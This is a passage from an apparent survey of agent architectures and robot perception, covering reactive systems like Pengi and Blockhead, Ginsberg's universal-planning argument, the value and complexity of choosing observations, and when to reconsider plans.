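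Agre and Chapman describe Pengi's game as "pretty decent" and admit that it regularly does silly things in situations for which they had not wired it. Chapman adds that Pengi works in only one domain, does not improve with practice, and cannot cope with some kinds of new situation. Agre and Chapman never claimed that plans are useless, and wrote that Pengi might need to consult one in tricky situations if Pengo became harder.

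### Ginsberg's counting argument

The main mathematical objection came from Matthew Ginsberg, a Stanford researcher, whose *Universal Planning* (1989) attacks the idea that an agent can look up its next action without thinking. He defines a universal plan as a function that gives an immediate action for every possible situation. The term came from Marcel Schoppers, who had proposed such plans for robots in unpredictable surroundings. Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan.

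Suppose an agent has n yes-or-no sensors and a possible actions, each of which it can take or not take. Its sensors can give 2ⁿ different combinations of readings. The number of possible universal plans is therefore

(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

Now suppose that the agent stores its plan as a circuit of g gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 possible kinds of gate, and each gate input and each action can be connected to any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

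16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Most plans can have a circuit of g gates only if the second number is about as large as the first. Setting them equal, with a single action that the agent either takes or does not take, gives these sizes:

| Sensors | Combinations of readings | Gates that most universal plans need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

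The circuit grows almost as fast as the number of situations. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must be able to do some thinking when it needs to act. His hard example was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", since nine blocks allow more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task, but Ginsberg complained that the plan used sensors designed specially for the task, such as one that detects how much of the word is complete.

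Chapman answered that the argument covers arbitrary functions, and that the functions agents need are far from arbitrary. The same argument, he wrote, would show that vision is impossible because it would take computation exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that let one small circuit handle many situations. He also pointed out that Pengi's markers store information between decisions, which Ginsberg's definition does not allow. He cited John Tsotsos's work on vision, according to which a little stored information can save a great deal of computation.

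Ginsberg had partly conceded the point about regularities. A computer that runs a planner is also a collection of gates, so his count would rule out planning too unless planning problems have some exploitable structure. The remaining dispute was over how much structure a given task has. In one of Ginsberg's examples, a person tries to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. The person might carry both blocks at once or put the baby in another room, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg doubted that a compact circuit could cover such cases, but his count does not rule it out. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended stored reactions as a way for an agent to respond faster by using more memory.

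Ginsberg assumes, only for simplicity, that the sensor readings are sufficient to determine the right action. For the upkeep of world models, this is the most important step in his argument. It gives his opponents the assumption they most need, because an agent whose sensors already supply everything relevant has no use for old information.

### Blockhead

Chapman took a day to write Blockhead, a program that solves a generalised version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, possible arrangements. Blockhead's central system has 152 gates.

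Blockhead accesses the scene through five markers. For each one, the visual system reports whether the marker is on a block, on the table or in empty space, and if it is on a block, which letter the block has. It also reports whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can move a marker by a set distance, make it jump to the next object in some direction, move it onto another marker, or have the visual system find a block with a given letter and put the marker there.

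| Marker | What it keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Square | the block in the original stack that Blockhead is copying |
| First triangle | a block with the same letter, to use in the copy |
| Second triangle | the top of the pile in which that block stands |
| Cross | the table |
| Hexagon | the place where the next block of the copy goes |

Chapman describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Put the square on any block. Move it down until it reaches the table, then up by one block. Make it jump to the right until there is nothing further right. It is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
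2. Find a block with the same letter and put the first triangle on it.
3. Move the second triangle up from that block until it reaches empty space, then down by one block. If the triangles are on different blocks, move the top block to the table and repeat.
4. When the triangles are on the same block, put that block where the hexagon is, and move the hexagon onto it.
5. Move the square up by one block. If it is in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise go back to step 2.

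The circuit is small because it ignores nearly everything that distinguishes the 10⁵⁶ arrangements. When other blocks cover the one it needs, it moves them to the table regardless of their letters or order. A planner that listed every block's letter and position would treat each arrangement as a separate state. Chapman concluded that the problem is easy with vision and that its difficulty comes from representation.

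Blockhead's vision, however, is simulated. Chapman acknowledges that the visual system has direct access to the data structures that define the blocks, and that he ignored noise and the difficulty of separating objects from their background. When the circuit requests a block with the letter E, the visual system finds one anywhere in the scene. Chapman can therefore say that Blockhead has no world model, but its visual system reads from a complete and always current description of the blocks. The delivery robot would be in the same position if it could request an open door anywhere in the building and immediately get a correct answer. With Blockhead, Chapman answers Ginsberg's argument about circuit size, using mostly general-purpose visual operations. But Blockhead provides no evidence about agents that can see only part of their surroundings.

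The markers can also become outdated. As Chapman describes the procedure, the square only moves up the original stack, and Blockhead does not go back to check blocks it has already placed. If the baby replaced a block low in the copy, Blockhead would finish with the wrong word. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon made a similar but more general point in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They argued that Pengi and similar systems are ordinary symbol systems, because the signal for the-bee-I-am-chasing stands for something outside the program and guides what it does. Whether that signal is a symbol depends partly on how one defines the word, but a marker for where the next block goes can be right or wrong, like any entry in a planner's record.

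### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, worked with physical robots, which could not read their surroundings from a database. He built their control systems in layers. In one early robot, the lowest layer moved the robot away from anything the sonar detected nearby, the second made it wander, and the third steered it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to movement and ran all the time, so the robot could move without first updating a central model. A higher layer could override a lower one's signals, but if the higher layer was slow or stopped working, the robot still avoided obstacles.

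A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. Because the can itself triggered the grasp, the arm's controller did not have to send the hand a message that it had reached a can, and the hand did not have to store one. The two parts therefore could not have conflicting information about where the can was.

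Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. He argued that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should look at it instead of consulting a description. He added that the robot has to sense the right things often enough. Herbert's fingers can easily meet this condition. For the delivery robot, door 7 itself is the best source of information about whether it is open, but checking it takes a three-minute drive.

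Brooks was arguing against the expectation that an agent needs "an objective model of the world with individuated entities, tracked and identified over time", as a passage reprinted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) shows. Many readers took him to be rejecting internal representations altogether. He protested against this reading in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), which gives "situatedness" and "embodiment" as the foundations of his approach. Maja Mataric even gave a map to Toto, a robot with Brooks's kind of layered control. Toto recognised landmarks with sonar and a compass, recorded how they were connected, and used this record to find its way back to places it could not see.

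### Acting on what is out of sight

David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts or reasoning, but he listed activities for which present sensing is not enough, such as predicting what other agents will do, taking precautions against dangers not yet in view, and following a new recipe. His point about dangers out of view does not depend on any special human ability. For example, a driver at a junction who sees a car coming from the right needs to remember it when a truck pulls up and blocks the view.

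The delivery robot's choice between door 7 (four minutes if it is open, 12 if it is closed) and the six-minute route without doors shows how much such a memory helps. A robot with no memory of the door must treat it as equally likely to be open or closed, so it expects door 7 to take eight minutes and always takes the six-minute route. If it remembers seeing the door open one minute ago, that observation will be four minutes old after the three-minute drive to the door, with an 88% chance of still being correct. The expected time through door 7 is then 4.9 minutes, about a minute less than the other route.

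Door 7 is the better choice only if the chance that it is open on arrival is above 75%, so the observation that it is open must be less than 7.4 minutes old when the robot sets out. A robot that kept only this observation and discarded it after 7.4 minutes would do as well on this choice as one that updated a full belief state for all 20 doors.

Brill, Wasson and colleagues, in *The Effective Field of View Paradigm*, built an agent on much the same principle. They noted that Pengi kept no memory of objects off the screen, and extended its markers to things the agent can no longer see. Each marker stores an object's role in the current task, its direction and distance from the agent, and what it looks like. The agent uses its own movements to recalculate the positions of unseen objects. Each marker also has a timer, which restarts whenever the agent sees the object. When the timer runs out,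 the agent looks for the object again. The timer would be short for a charging rhinoceros and long for a parked jeep.

Brill and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated landscape where an agent collects berries and avoids a predator. The agent received only images from its own viewpoint, so trees and rocks could block its view. Agents that used markers to remember berries travelled less far between them than an agent without markers. Remembering two berries was better than remembering one, because the agent already had a next destination when it reached the first. A third, fourth or fifth marker made no measurable difference, since the situation usually changed before the agent could use it.

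The agent with markers also escaped from about 70% of its encounters with the predator, against about 30% for an agent without them. This difference cannot be attributed to memory alone, because the agent without markers had no strategy for avoiding predators and escaped only by chance. Brill and colleagues could not build a memoryless agent that tried to hide, because hiding requires an estimate of where the unseen predator is.

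The berry results support Agre's objection to completeness, since the extra entries brought no measurable benefit. The results also suggest that his dilemma about computation is mainly a problem for large models. His other two objections apply even to a model with a single entry. To keep one marker on the predator, Brill and colleagues had to add a way to recognise the predator when it reappeared, a way to update its position while it was hidden, and a timer suited to its speed. A wrongly set timer would leave the agent running from a place the predator had already left.

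The agent could turn its neck independently of its body but could look in only one direction at a time. If the timers for the predator and a berry ran out together, it had to decide which to look for first, and the marker for the other continued to age in the meantime.

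## Why choosing what to observe is as hard as planning

A robot with one movable camera has to decide where to point it, and each look may take time or require the robot to drive somewhere. The robot therefore has to plan its observations as well as its other actions. In general, choosing what to observe is as hard as planning, although some common cases are much easier.

### Active perception

*Active perception* (Bajcsy, 1988) treated seeing as a control problem, whereas many early vision programs tried to interpret whatever image they received. In Bajcsy's approach, a program interprets the images it has so far and uses that interpretation to decide how to move, aim or focus the camera next. Bajcsy described this as a search for a sequence of steps that minimises a loss while seeking the most information. This is close to the definition of a plan, except that the steps are observations.

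In *Revisiting Active Perception*, Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016) list five things an agent must decide about sensing: why to sense, what to look at, how to set up the sensor, when to look, and where to look from. They treat the first as essential, since almost any robot settles at least one of the others in some way. In their example, a robot making a Greek salad at a cluttered table needs a knife, so it scans the places where one is likely to be. If it finds none, it can look from another side or move objects such as the bowl, which may be hiding the knife. Moving the bowl is a physical action that the robot takes only in order to see.

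Early robots needed a lot of time for each look at their surroundings. Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart had a television camera that slid from side to side to view the scene from several positions. The cart drove one metre at a time, then stopped for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the images and planned the next stretch. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs in about five hours. If someone had moved a chair during one of those stops, the cart's latest pictures would have been out of date before it drove on.

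Aiming a camera can also save computation. Dana Ballard argued in *Animate vision* (1991) that a system that controls its gaze can work with very low-resolution images, because it can look wherever it needs more detail. Keeping the camera fixed on an object also gives the robot a point of reference, so it can guide its hand relative to the object without working out where either is in the room. Bajcsy and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Tsotsos that analysing a guided series of images can take far less computation than analysing one image without guidance, but only under certain conditions.

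### A learner that controls its own gaze

Chapman and Agre decided by hand when Pengi should move its markers. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, tried to build a program that could learn this itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns how much future reward to expect from each situation.

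In their task, a conveyor belt brings a pile of four coloured blocks, exactly one of them green. The program earns a reward of 5,000 for picking up the green block, but it can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. It has two markers, one that sets where the hand will act and one that only gathers information. For each marker, the program senses a few facts, including the colour of the marked object and the number of blocks stacked above it. The program can tell how many blocks it still has to remove if the second marker is on the green block, but if that marker is on a blue block elsewhere, piles with different numbers of blocks on top of the green one can look identical.

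This is perceptual aliasing. It usually does harm when two situations look the same but need different actions. Whitehead and Ballard use the term more broadly, and their simplest example shows that aliasing can mislead a learner even when the same action is right in both situations.

The example has seven positions in a row, numbered 0 to 6, followed by a goal. The learner can step left or right. It receives 5,000 on reaching the goal, and each further step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.8. Stepping right is always best, but positions 2 and 5 look the same, so the learner has only one estimate for the two. Suppose it always steps right and updates each estimate from the one that follows. Its estimates will then settle at about these values:

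| Position | True value | Estimate when 2 and 5 look the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 2,688 |
| 3 | 2,560 | 1,720 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 2,150 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 2,688 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

At position 3, a step left now seems to lead to a value of 2,688 and a step right to only 2,150. The learner starts stepping left, which takes it back to position 2, five steps from the goal. Once it moves back and forth between positions 2 and 3, it seldom reaches position 5, so the shared estimate falls and stepping right looks better again. It then reaches position 5 more often, and the estimate rises. The learner keeps switching between policies and never settles on the best one, even if it starts with that policy.

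The program in the block task also has a circular problem. It has to look at the right block to learn which actions work, but it has to know which actions work to learn which block is right.

Whitehead and Ballard's remedy is to look several times before acting. The program moves its attention marker four times before each physical action, which gives it up to five views of the same pile. It then finds the combination of view and action with the highest estimated value, carries out that action, and attributes the result to that combination. If the result is worse than the estimate, the program resets the estimate to zero; otherwise it updates the estimate as usual. A view that mixes up different situations averages their values, so its estimate will eventually be too high, while a view that identifies the situation correctly can keep its estimate once the program has learned the later steps.

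The program learned to solve easy piles before harder ones. At the beginning it failed on almost every pile within its limit of 30 steps. After 1,000 piles it failed on fewer than 5%, and on average it took about 25% more steps than necessary, partly because it chose a random action a tenth of the time to keep exploring. When three blocks covered the green one, it still failed about 10% of the time.

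The remedy works only if the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Whitehead and Ballard acknowledge that one accident, such as a stack tipping over, can destroy an otherwise perfect policy, because the program attributes the bad result to the view. Outside changes would do the same damage. If a colleague added a block to the pile after the program looked but before it grasped, the program would erase a correct estimate.

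The program also needs at least one view that is sufficient by itself, because it has no memory. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who hears the exit bell and has to remember it until the next stop. The delivery robot has the same problem with a door that is out of sight.

### Visual search with and without a task

Even a single image can contain too much to examine. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (Tsotsos, 1989) compares two ways of searching an image for a target. In the unguided version, a program can quickly check whether a given group of pixels is the target, but it can't use knowledge of the target to choose which groups to check. It may therefore have to check every group, and an image of only 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In the guided version, the program uses the task to direct its search.

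Tsotsos proved that unguided visual search is NP-complete in the size of the image, which means that it is NP-hard but a program can quickly check a proposed solution. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which pixels belong to an object. With guidance, search time grows only in proportion to the number of items in the display.

Tsotsos took this as strong evidence against theories of vision that start from the image alone. Kube (1991), in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-complete*, objected to how Tsotsos applied the result to living things. Faster methods exist for the same problem, but they may not give exact answers. Tsotsos replied that those methods rely on steps with no counterpart in the brain. Their dispute is mostly about brains, and a robot's designer can use any method that works.

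The delivery robot can also use its task to narrow what it might check, since it needs to consider only the three doors on its route. But it still has to decide whether checking any of them is worth the time.

### The value of one look

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it observes something before it chooses. For a journey, the agent first calculates the expected time of the best route without the observation. It then finds the expected time of the best route for each possible result of the observation, and averages those times according to how likely each result is. The value of the observation is the first time minus this average.

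Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. One goes through a door and takes 5 minutes if the door is open and 15 if it is closed. The other has no doors and takes 8 minutes. Let p be the probability that the door is open. Assume for now that looking at the door is instant, uses no resources and always gives the correct answer, and that the door stays as it is until the robot has passed.

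Without a look, the door route takes 5p + 15(1 − p), or 15 − 10p, minutes on average. This is less than 8 minutes if p is above 0.7. With a look, the robot takes the door route if the door is open and the other route if it is closed, for an average of 5p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 3p, minutes. The value of the look is therefore

- 7(1 − p) minutes if p is above 0.7, because the look can save the robot from a closed door;
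- 3p minutes if p is below 0.7, because the look can reveal that the faster route is available.

If the door switches once every 30 minutes on average, as in the building with 20 doors, the results are as follows:

| Last observation | Chance that the door is open | Best route without a look | Value of a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 1 minute ago | 97% | door | 0.2 minutes |
| Open, 5 minutes ago | 86% | door | 1.0 minutes |
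| Open, 14 minutes ago | 70% | other | 2.1 minutes |
| Open, 19 minutes ago | 64% | other | 1.9 minutes |
| Open, 60 minutes ago | 51% | other | 1.5 minutes |
| Closed, 1 minute ago | 3% | other | 0.1 minutes |
| Closed, 19 minutes ago | 36% | other | 1.1 minutes |

Looking at the door is most valuable when the two routes are about equally good. After about 14 minutes the value of looking falls, even though the robot keeps getting less certain about the door. So a robot that always checked whatever it was least sure of would often make the wrong choice. When a look takes a minute, it is worthwhile only if the robot last saw the door open more than about 5 minutes ago or closed more than about 16 minutes ago.

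Sensor errors can make a look worthless. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, a look at the door seen open 19 minutes ago is still worth about 1.5 minutes, but a look at the door seen open one minute ago is worth nothing. Even if the sensor reported that the second door was closed, the probability that it was open would still be 77%, so the robot would take the door route anyway. Elfes (1991), in *Dynamic Control of Robot Perception Using Stochastic Spatial Models*, similarly used models of sensor error to calculate the utility of sensing actions for a mobile robot.

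These calculations are easy because there are only two routes. To value a look in general, the agent has to work out the best plan for each possible result. That plan may include more looks, whose value depends on what the agent does after them. An agent that takes five looks at 20 doors, with two possible results per look, has 3.2 million fixed lists of looks to choose from. If each choice can depend on the results so far, a plan has to specify 31 choices, one for each series of results that could come before a look, so there are 20³¹, or about 2 × 10⁴⁰, possible plans.

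### What "as hard as planning" means

A problem can have many possibilities and still be easy, since a clever method might avoid going through them all. Complexity theorists therefore compare problems by translating one into another. Showing that choosing observations is as hard as planning requires translating in both directions.

A designer can easily turn a choice of observations into a planning problem. In a POMDP, looking is an action like any other, so the designer can add "look at door 7", which takes a minute and returns the door's state, subject to sensor error. A program that could find the best policy for any POMDP would therefore also choose the best observations, so choosing what to observe is no harder than finding the best policy for any POMDP.

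The reverse translation turns any classical planning problem into an observation problem by using an observation that is available only after other actions. If the planning problem is to get BOX1 into room R1, for example, we add a lamp that the robot can see only when the box is in R1. The robot can then find out whether the lamp is on if and only if it can get the box into R1. A program that could always decide which observations are obtainable would therefore also solve every classical planning problem.

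Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS planning, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Deciding whether an agent can make a particular observation is therefore PSPACE-hard too, even if the agent knows everything except the state of the lamp. The same translation works when actions have uncertain results, because the agent's best chance of seeing the lamp equals its best chance of reaching the goal.

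The lamp example is artificial, but real observations often need preparation too. A robot may have to clear a table, open a box or drive to the mailroom before it can look. If it needs no preparation, the lamp argument does not apply, and the difficulty of choosing observations must have another source.

### Results on sensing alone

Suppose a robot has to look into n rooms and can see a room only from inside. Moving to an adjacent room takes one minute, and the robot has n − 1 minutes. It can finish in time only if it follows a path that goes through every room exactly once. Deciding whether such a path exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. Planning the robot's observations is therefore NP-hard even with a perfect map, a perfect sensor, an unchanging world, and no other task.

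In a real search, the robot also does not know where the target is. Bajcsy and colleagues report that Ye and Tsotsos studied how a robot should choose the actions most likely to find an object within a fixed limit on effort. They proved that this problem is NP-hard too. They also designed a search strategy that is not guaranteed to be the best, and several robots, including an intelligent wheelchair, later used it to find objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

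Choosing what to observe can be hard even when travel takes no time. Suppose the robot can see several doors at once from certain landings and wants to see all 20 from as few landings as possible. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The choice can also be hard when each test result determines what to test next, as when a doctor narrows down a diagnosis. Hyafil and Rivest proved in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees Is NP-Complete* (1976) that it is NP-complete to decide whether yes-or-no tests can identify an unknown item within a given average number of tests.

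Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied statistically related quantities, such as temperatures in neighbouring rooms, where observing one gives some information about the rest. They found that choosing the best set of observations is hard even when the network of relations contains no loops. In some simple networks, even calculating the value of a given set of observations is hard.

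These results all concern agents whose only goal is to gather information. Most of them establish only NP-hardness, whereas classical planning is PSPACE-hard, so they do not show that sensing alone is as hard as planning in general. Sensing becomes as hard as planning when an agent has to combine it with other actions.

### Results on sensing combined with acting

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis measured the effect of observation by comparing agents that can see everything, something or nothing. These agents have a limited number of steps and a complete list of possible states.

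If the agent always sees the current state, a program can find the best plan in a manageable amount of time by starting from the last step and working backwards, choosing the best action for each state at each step. If the agent sees nothing, its plan is a fixed list of actions. The list is short, and a program can quickly calculate how well a given list will do, but finding the best one is NP-complete. If the agent sees part of the state, its next action may depend on everything it has observed. The plan then needs a branch for every possible series of observations, and the number of branches can double with each step. Finding the best plan in this case is PSPACE-complete.

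Boutilier and colleagues note that AI researchers usually describe states by their features, such as whether there is mail and where the robot is, which is much more compact than listing every state. Jussi Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) analyses problems described this way. The agent needs a plan that is certain to reach the goal, even though each action can have several possible results.

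| What the agent can see | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis: states in a list, limited steps | Rintanen: states described by features |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Nothing | NP-complete | exponential memory |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | doubly exponential time |

The last column lists the resources that a program may need in the worst case. The doubly exponential figure reflects what the planner has to keep track of. Five doors have 32 combinations of open and closed, but the agent may not know which one is actual, and there are about 4.3 billion sets of combinations that it might consider possible. A sixth door raises this number to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

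Partial observation is the hardest case in both columns, apparently harder than having no sensors. Sensors give an agent many more plans to choose from, which makes the best one harder to find. That plan is still at least as good as the best plan without them, because the agent can always ignore its sensors.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that if there is no limit on the number of steps, no program can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Their proof covers agents that observe nothing, so the problem is undecidable even without observation.

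A plan may also be hard to find but easy to check. In *On Planning while Learning*, Safra and Tennenholtz consider an agent that knows its surroundings behave in one of several ways, but not which. For example, a doctor may have a list of possible injuries, and a treatment that helps with one may be fatal with another. If a harmless test can tell the two injuries apart, the doctor can test before treating. The doctor has to learn enough to treat the patient without doing anything that would be disastrous for an injury that is still possible.

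Safra and Tennenholtz show that finding such a plan is PSPACE-hard in general. When the possible observations and behaviours are few enough to list, every solvable problem has a plan of manageable size that a program can check quickly. Finding the plan still appears intractable, so they suggest that a human designer could propose plans for a program to check. Their results assume that the actual behaviour never changes. The doctor's patient has the same injury throughout, so whatever the doctor learns about it remains true. A robot that learns the state of a door cannot rely on this, because the door may later be opened or closed.

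*Epistemic Planning with Attention as a Bounded Resource* (Belardinelli and Rendsvig, 2021) limits what agents can observe by giving each one a fixed amount of attention, which it uses up by asking questions. In one example, an agent wants to know whether two theorems are true. If it tries to prove both together, it runs out of attention and learns nothing. If it proves one and then looks up the fact that this one implies the other, it learns both. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a successful plan exists in this framework. The problem becomes decidable if every real question uses up attention, because all the agents eventually run out and nothing further can change. The framework allows several agents to reason about one another's knowledge, so the undecidability result does not necessarily apply to one robot checking doors.

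Before the agent begins to act, a designer may also have to decide which sensors to buy. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What Should Be Observed for Optimal Reward in POMDPs?*, ask whether a designer with a fixed budget for observations can bring the agent's expected cost below a given limit. They prove that this question is undecidable in general but decidable for agents without memory, whose next action depends only on their current observation.

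An older experiment shows how sensing and acting can interfere with each other. In *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*, Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini tested a planner called BUMP on a robot that has to close three toolboxes, each with a particular bolt. The robot needs a wrench of the right size for each bolt, and the wrenches are in the boxes. If BUMP does not know a bolt's size, it can plan to measure it with a sensor, or it can assume a default size and continue planning. To measure a bolt, the robot has to start acting before the plan is complete, so it may bolt a box shut and later discover that a wrench it still needs is inside.

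Krebsbach and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the robot never had to undo anything. With the best strategy for each case, BUMP succeeded in 37% of their test problems when all three sizes were unknown and in 67% when two were unknown. Suppose all three are unknown and BUMP assumes a size for one bolt, with probability r of being right. If it has perfect sensors for the other two, its chance of success is 0.67r. This is better than measuring all three if r is above 0.37 ÷ 0.67, or 0.55, so a guess that is right 55% of the time can be as good as a perfect sensor.

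This result depends on the task and on a strict definition of success, and the researchers chose difficult problems. When mistakes can be corrected, the comparison also has to include the effort of correcting them. Still, the experiment shows that the value of an observation depends on when the agent can make it. Krebsbach and colleagues also report that calculating the best mixture of measuring and guessing soon becomes intractable as the number of unknowns grows.

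### Where the problem is easier

These hardness results all describe the worst case, so choosing what to observe in a particular building may still be easy. Bajcsy and colleagues make a similar point about computer vision, where successful object-recognition programs handle many useful images with an acceptable number of errors, although the general problem remains as hard as before.

Some kinds of problem are tractable in every instance. Krause and Guestrin found an efficient method for quantities that form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before it, such as the state of a single door from minute to minute. If the robot looks at the door at noon and sees its exact state, earlier looks add no information about the afternoon, so the best times to look in the afternoon do not depend on what the robot saw in the morning. A program can therefore choose times for short stretches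 of the day separately and combine the results, without comparing every possible set of times.

For other problems, a simple greedy method often comes close to the best result. At each step, it chooses the look that adds the most value to those already chosen. Suppose the robot can see doors 1 to 10 from the north landing, doors 11 to 20 from the south landing, and six doors of each group from the atrium, but has time to stop at only two of these three places. A greedy program chooses the atrium first because the robot can see 12 doors from there. Either landing then adds four more, for a total of 16. The best choice is the two landings, from which the robot can see all 20.

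Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy choice cannot do much worse than this if an extra look never reduces the total value and returns diminish, so that a look adds less value the more the agent has already seen. Suppose the best set of k looks has value V. Whatever the program has chosen so far, adding all k of those looks would bring the total to at least V. Because returns diminish, adding just one of them, if it is the best one, must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap to V. The greedy program chooses a look at least as good as that one, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V, which is always less than 37%. For two looks the limit is 25%, and in the example with the landings the greedy program falls 20% short.

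The guarantee applies when only the number of looks is limited, so it does not directly cover a robot that has to drive different distances between them. It also fails if returns do not diminish. Suppose the 5-minute route has two doors and takes 15 minutes if either is closed. The other route still takes 8 minutes, and each door is equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the other. Both doors are open with probability 0.25, so without a look the robot takes the 8-minute route. Looking at one door does not help, because even if it is open, the other may be closed, and the two-door route takes 10 minutes on average. But if the robot looks at both doors, its average time falls to 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 8, or 7.25 minutes.

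A greedy program would give each look a value of zero and never make either. If a look takes 0.2 minutes, the best plan is to check one door and then check the other only if the first is open. This takes 1.5 looks on average, or 0.3 minutes, and saves 0.75 minutes of driving. To find this plan, the program has to consider the first look together with what it might do next, since that look has no value by itself.

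## When to reconsider a plan: experiments from 1988 to 2001

After an observation, an agent has to decide whether to reconsider, which means stopping to check whether its current plan is still the right one. A delivery robot that sees an open door on its way to the mailroom can keep to its route or stop to work out whether the door offers a faster one. Reconsideration takes time, and the world keeps changing in the meantime, so an agent that reconsiders after every observation may get very little done.

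### Committing to a plan in order to think less

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that plans are useful partly because they save an agent from further thinking. Decision theory describes an agent that compares all its available actions and picks the one with the highest expected value. But the comparison takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the facts behind it are to change before the agent finishes. AI planners had a similar weakness, since even those that could replan after a failure assumed that the world would not change while they replanned.

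Bratman and colleagues proposed commitment as the remedy. Once an agent has decided to attend a meeting, it stops asking whether to go. It can concentrate on how to get there on time, ignore options that would make it miss the meeting, and plan the rest of its day around it. This works only if plans are fairly stable, because an agent that constantly reconsiders its plan saves no thinking.

Plans should also be partial. An agent can decide to buy a book without yet deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay. If it later spends all its cash on lunch, it can still buy the book with a credit card, whereas a plan to pay in cash would fail. A partial plan therefore depends on fewer predictions about the future.

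The architecture, known as IRMA, stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, the intentions that make up its current plans, and a library of recipes for action. Four processes use this information:

- The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill the gaps in existing plans, such as going to the library or the bookshop to get a book.
- The opportunity analyser proposes new options when the agent perceives a change in its surroundings.
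- The filtering process has two parts. A compatibility filter blocks options that conflict with existing plans, and a filter override lets some of them through anyway if they meet conditions set in advance.
- The deliberation process weighs the options that get through and turns the chosen ones into intentions.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. One suggestion is to compare only the times and places of actions, which a program can do quickly. Another is to accept a useful but imperfect filter, which may let some conflicting options through or block some compatible ones.

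### When caution pays

When an option conflicts with the agent's plan, the override may or may not trigger deliberation, and deliberation may or may not be worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it does not. They illustrate the outcomes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, plans to replace it, and brings a new one.

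| What Rosie finds on arrival | Does it reconsider? | What deliberation leads to, or would have led to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | yes | turning it up, which is far cheaper | caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | yes | a repair, which is only slightly better and took long to decide on | caution does not pay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | yes | the original plan | caution does not pay |
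| A spare tube of a worse kind | no | the original plan | boldness pays |
| A spare tube of a slightly better kind, and the choice is easy | no | using the spare | boldness does not pay |
| A spare tube of a slightly better kind, but choosing would hold up important work | no | using the spare | boldness pays |

In the last case Rosie uses the worse tube, even though it would have chosen the other one if it had thought about it. This is still the right behaviour, because the better tube is not worth the delay.

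No override can get every case right. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an override triggered deliberation exactly when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent would not need to deliberate, since it could switch to the new option whenever the override fired. Real overrides have to be beneficial on average. Suppose reconsidering takes Rosie two minutes and saves 15 minutes one time in five. Rosie then saves an average of three minutes for every two it spends, so it should reconsider, even though it wastes the two minutes four times out of five. A less sensitive override would waste less time, but Rosie would miss some of the savings.

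All six cases begin when Rosie arrives and sees the terminal. The override can respond only to an option that some process has proposed, and the opportunity analyser proposes options only after the agent perceives a change. If the fault had disappeared while Rosie was fetching the tube, neither part of the filter would have reacted. Bratman and colleagues leave open how an agent should monitor its earlier plans as its beliefs change.

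### The Tileworld

How sensitive an override should be depends on the environment, so it needs to be tested experimentally. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world built for such tests. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and scoring points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there. The experimenter can vary how quickly the world changes, how much the holes differ in difficulty and reward, and how the agent decides when to think. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of controlling reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

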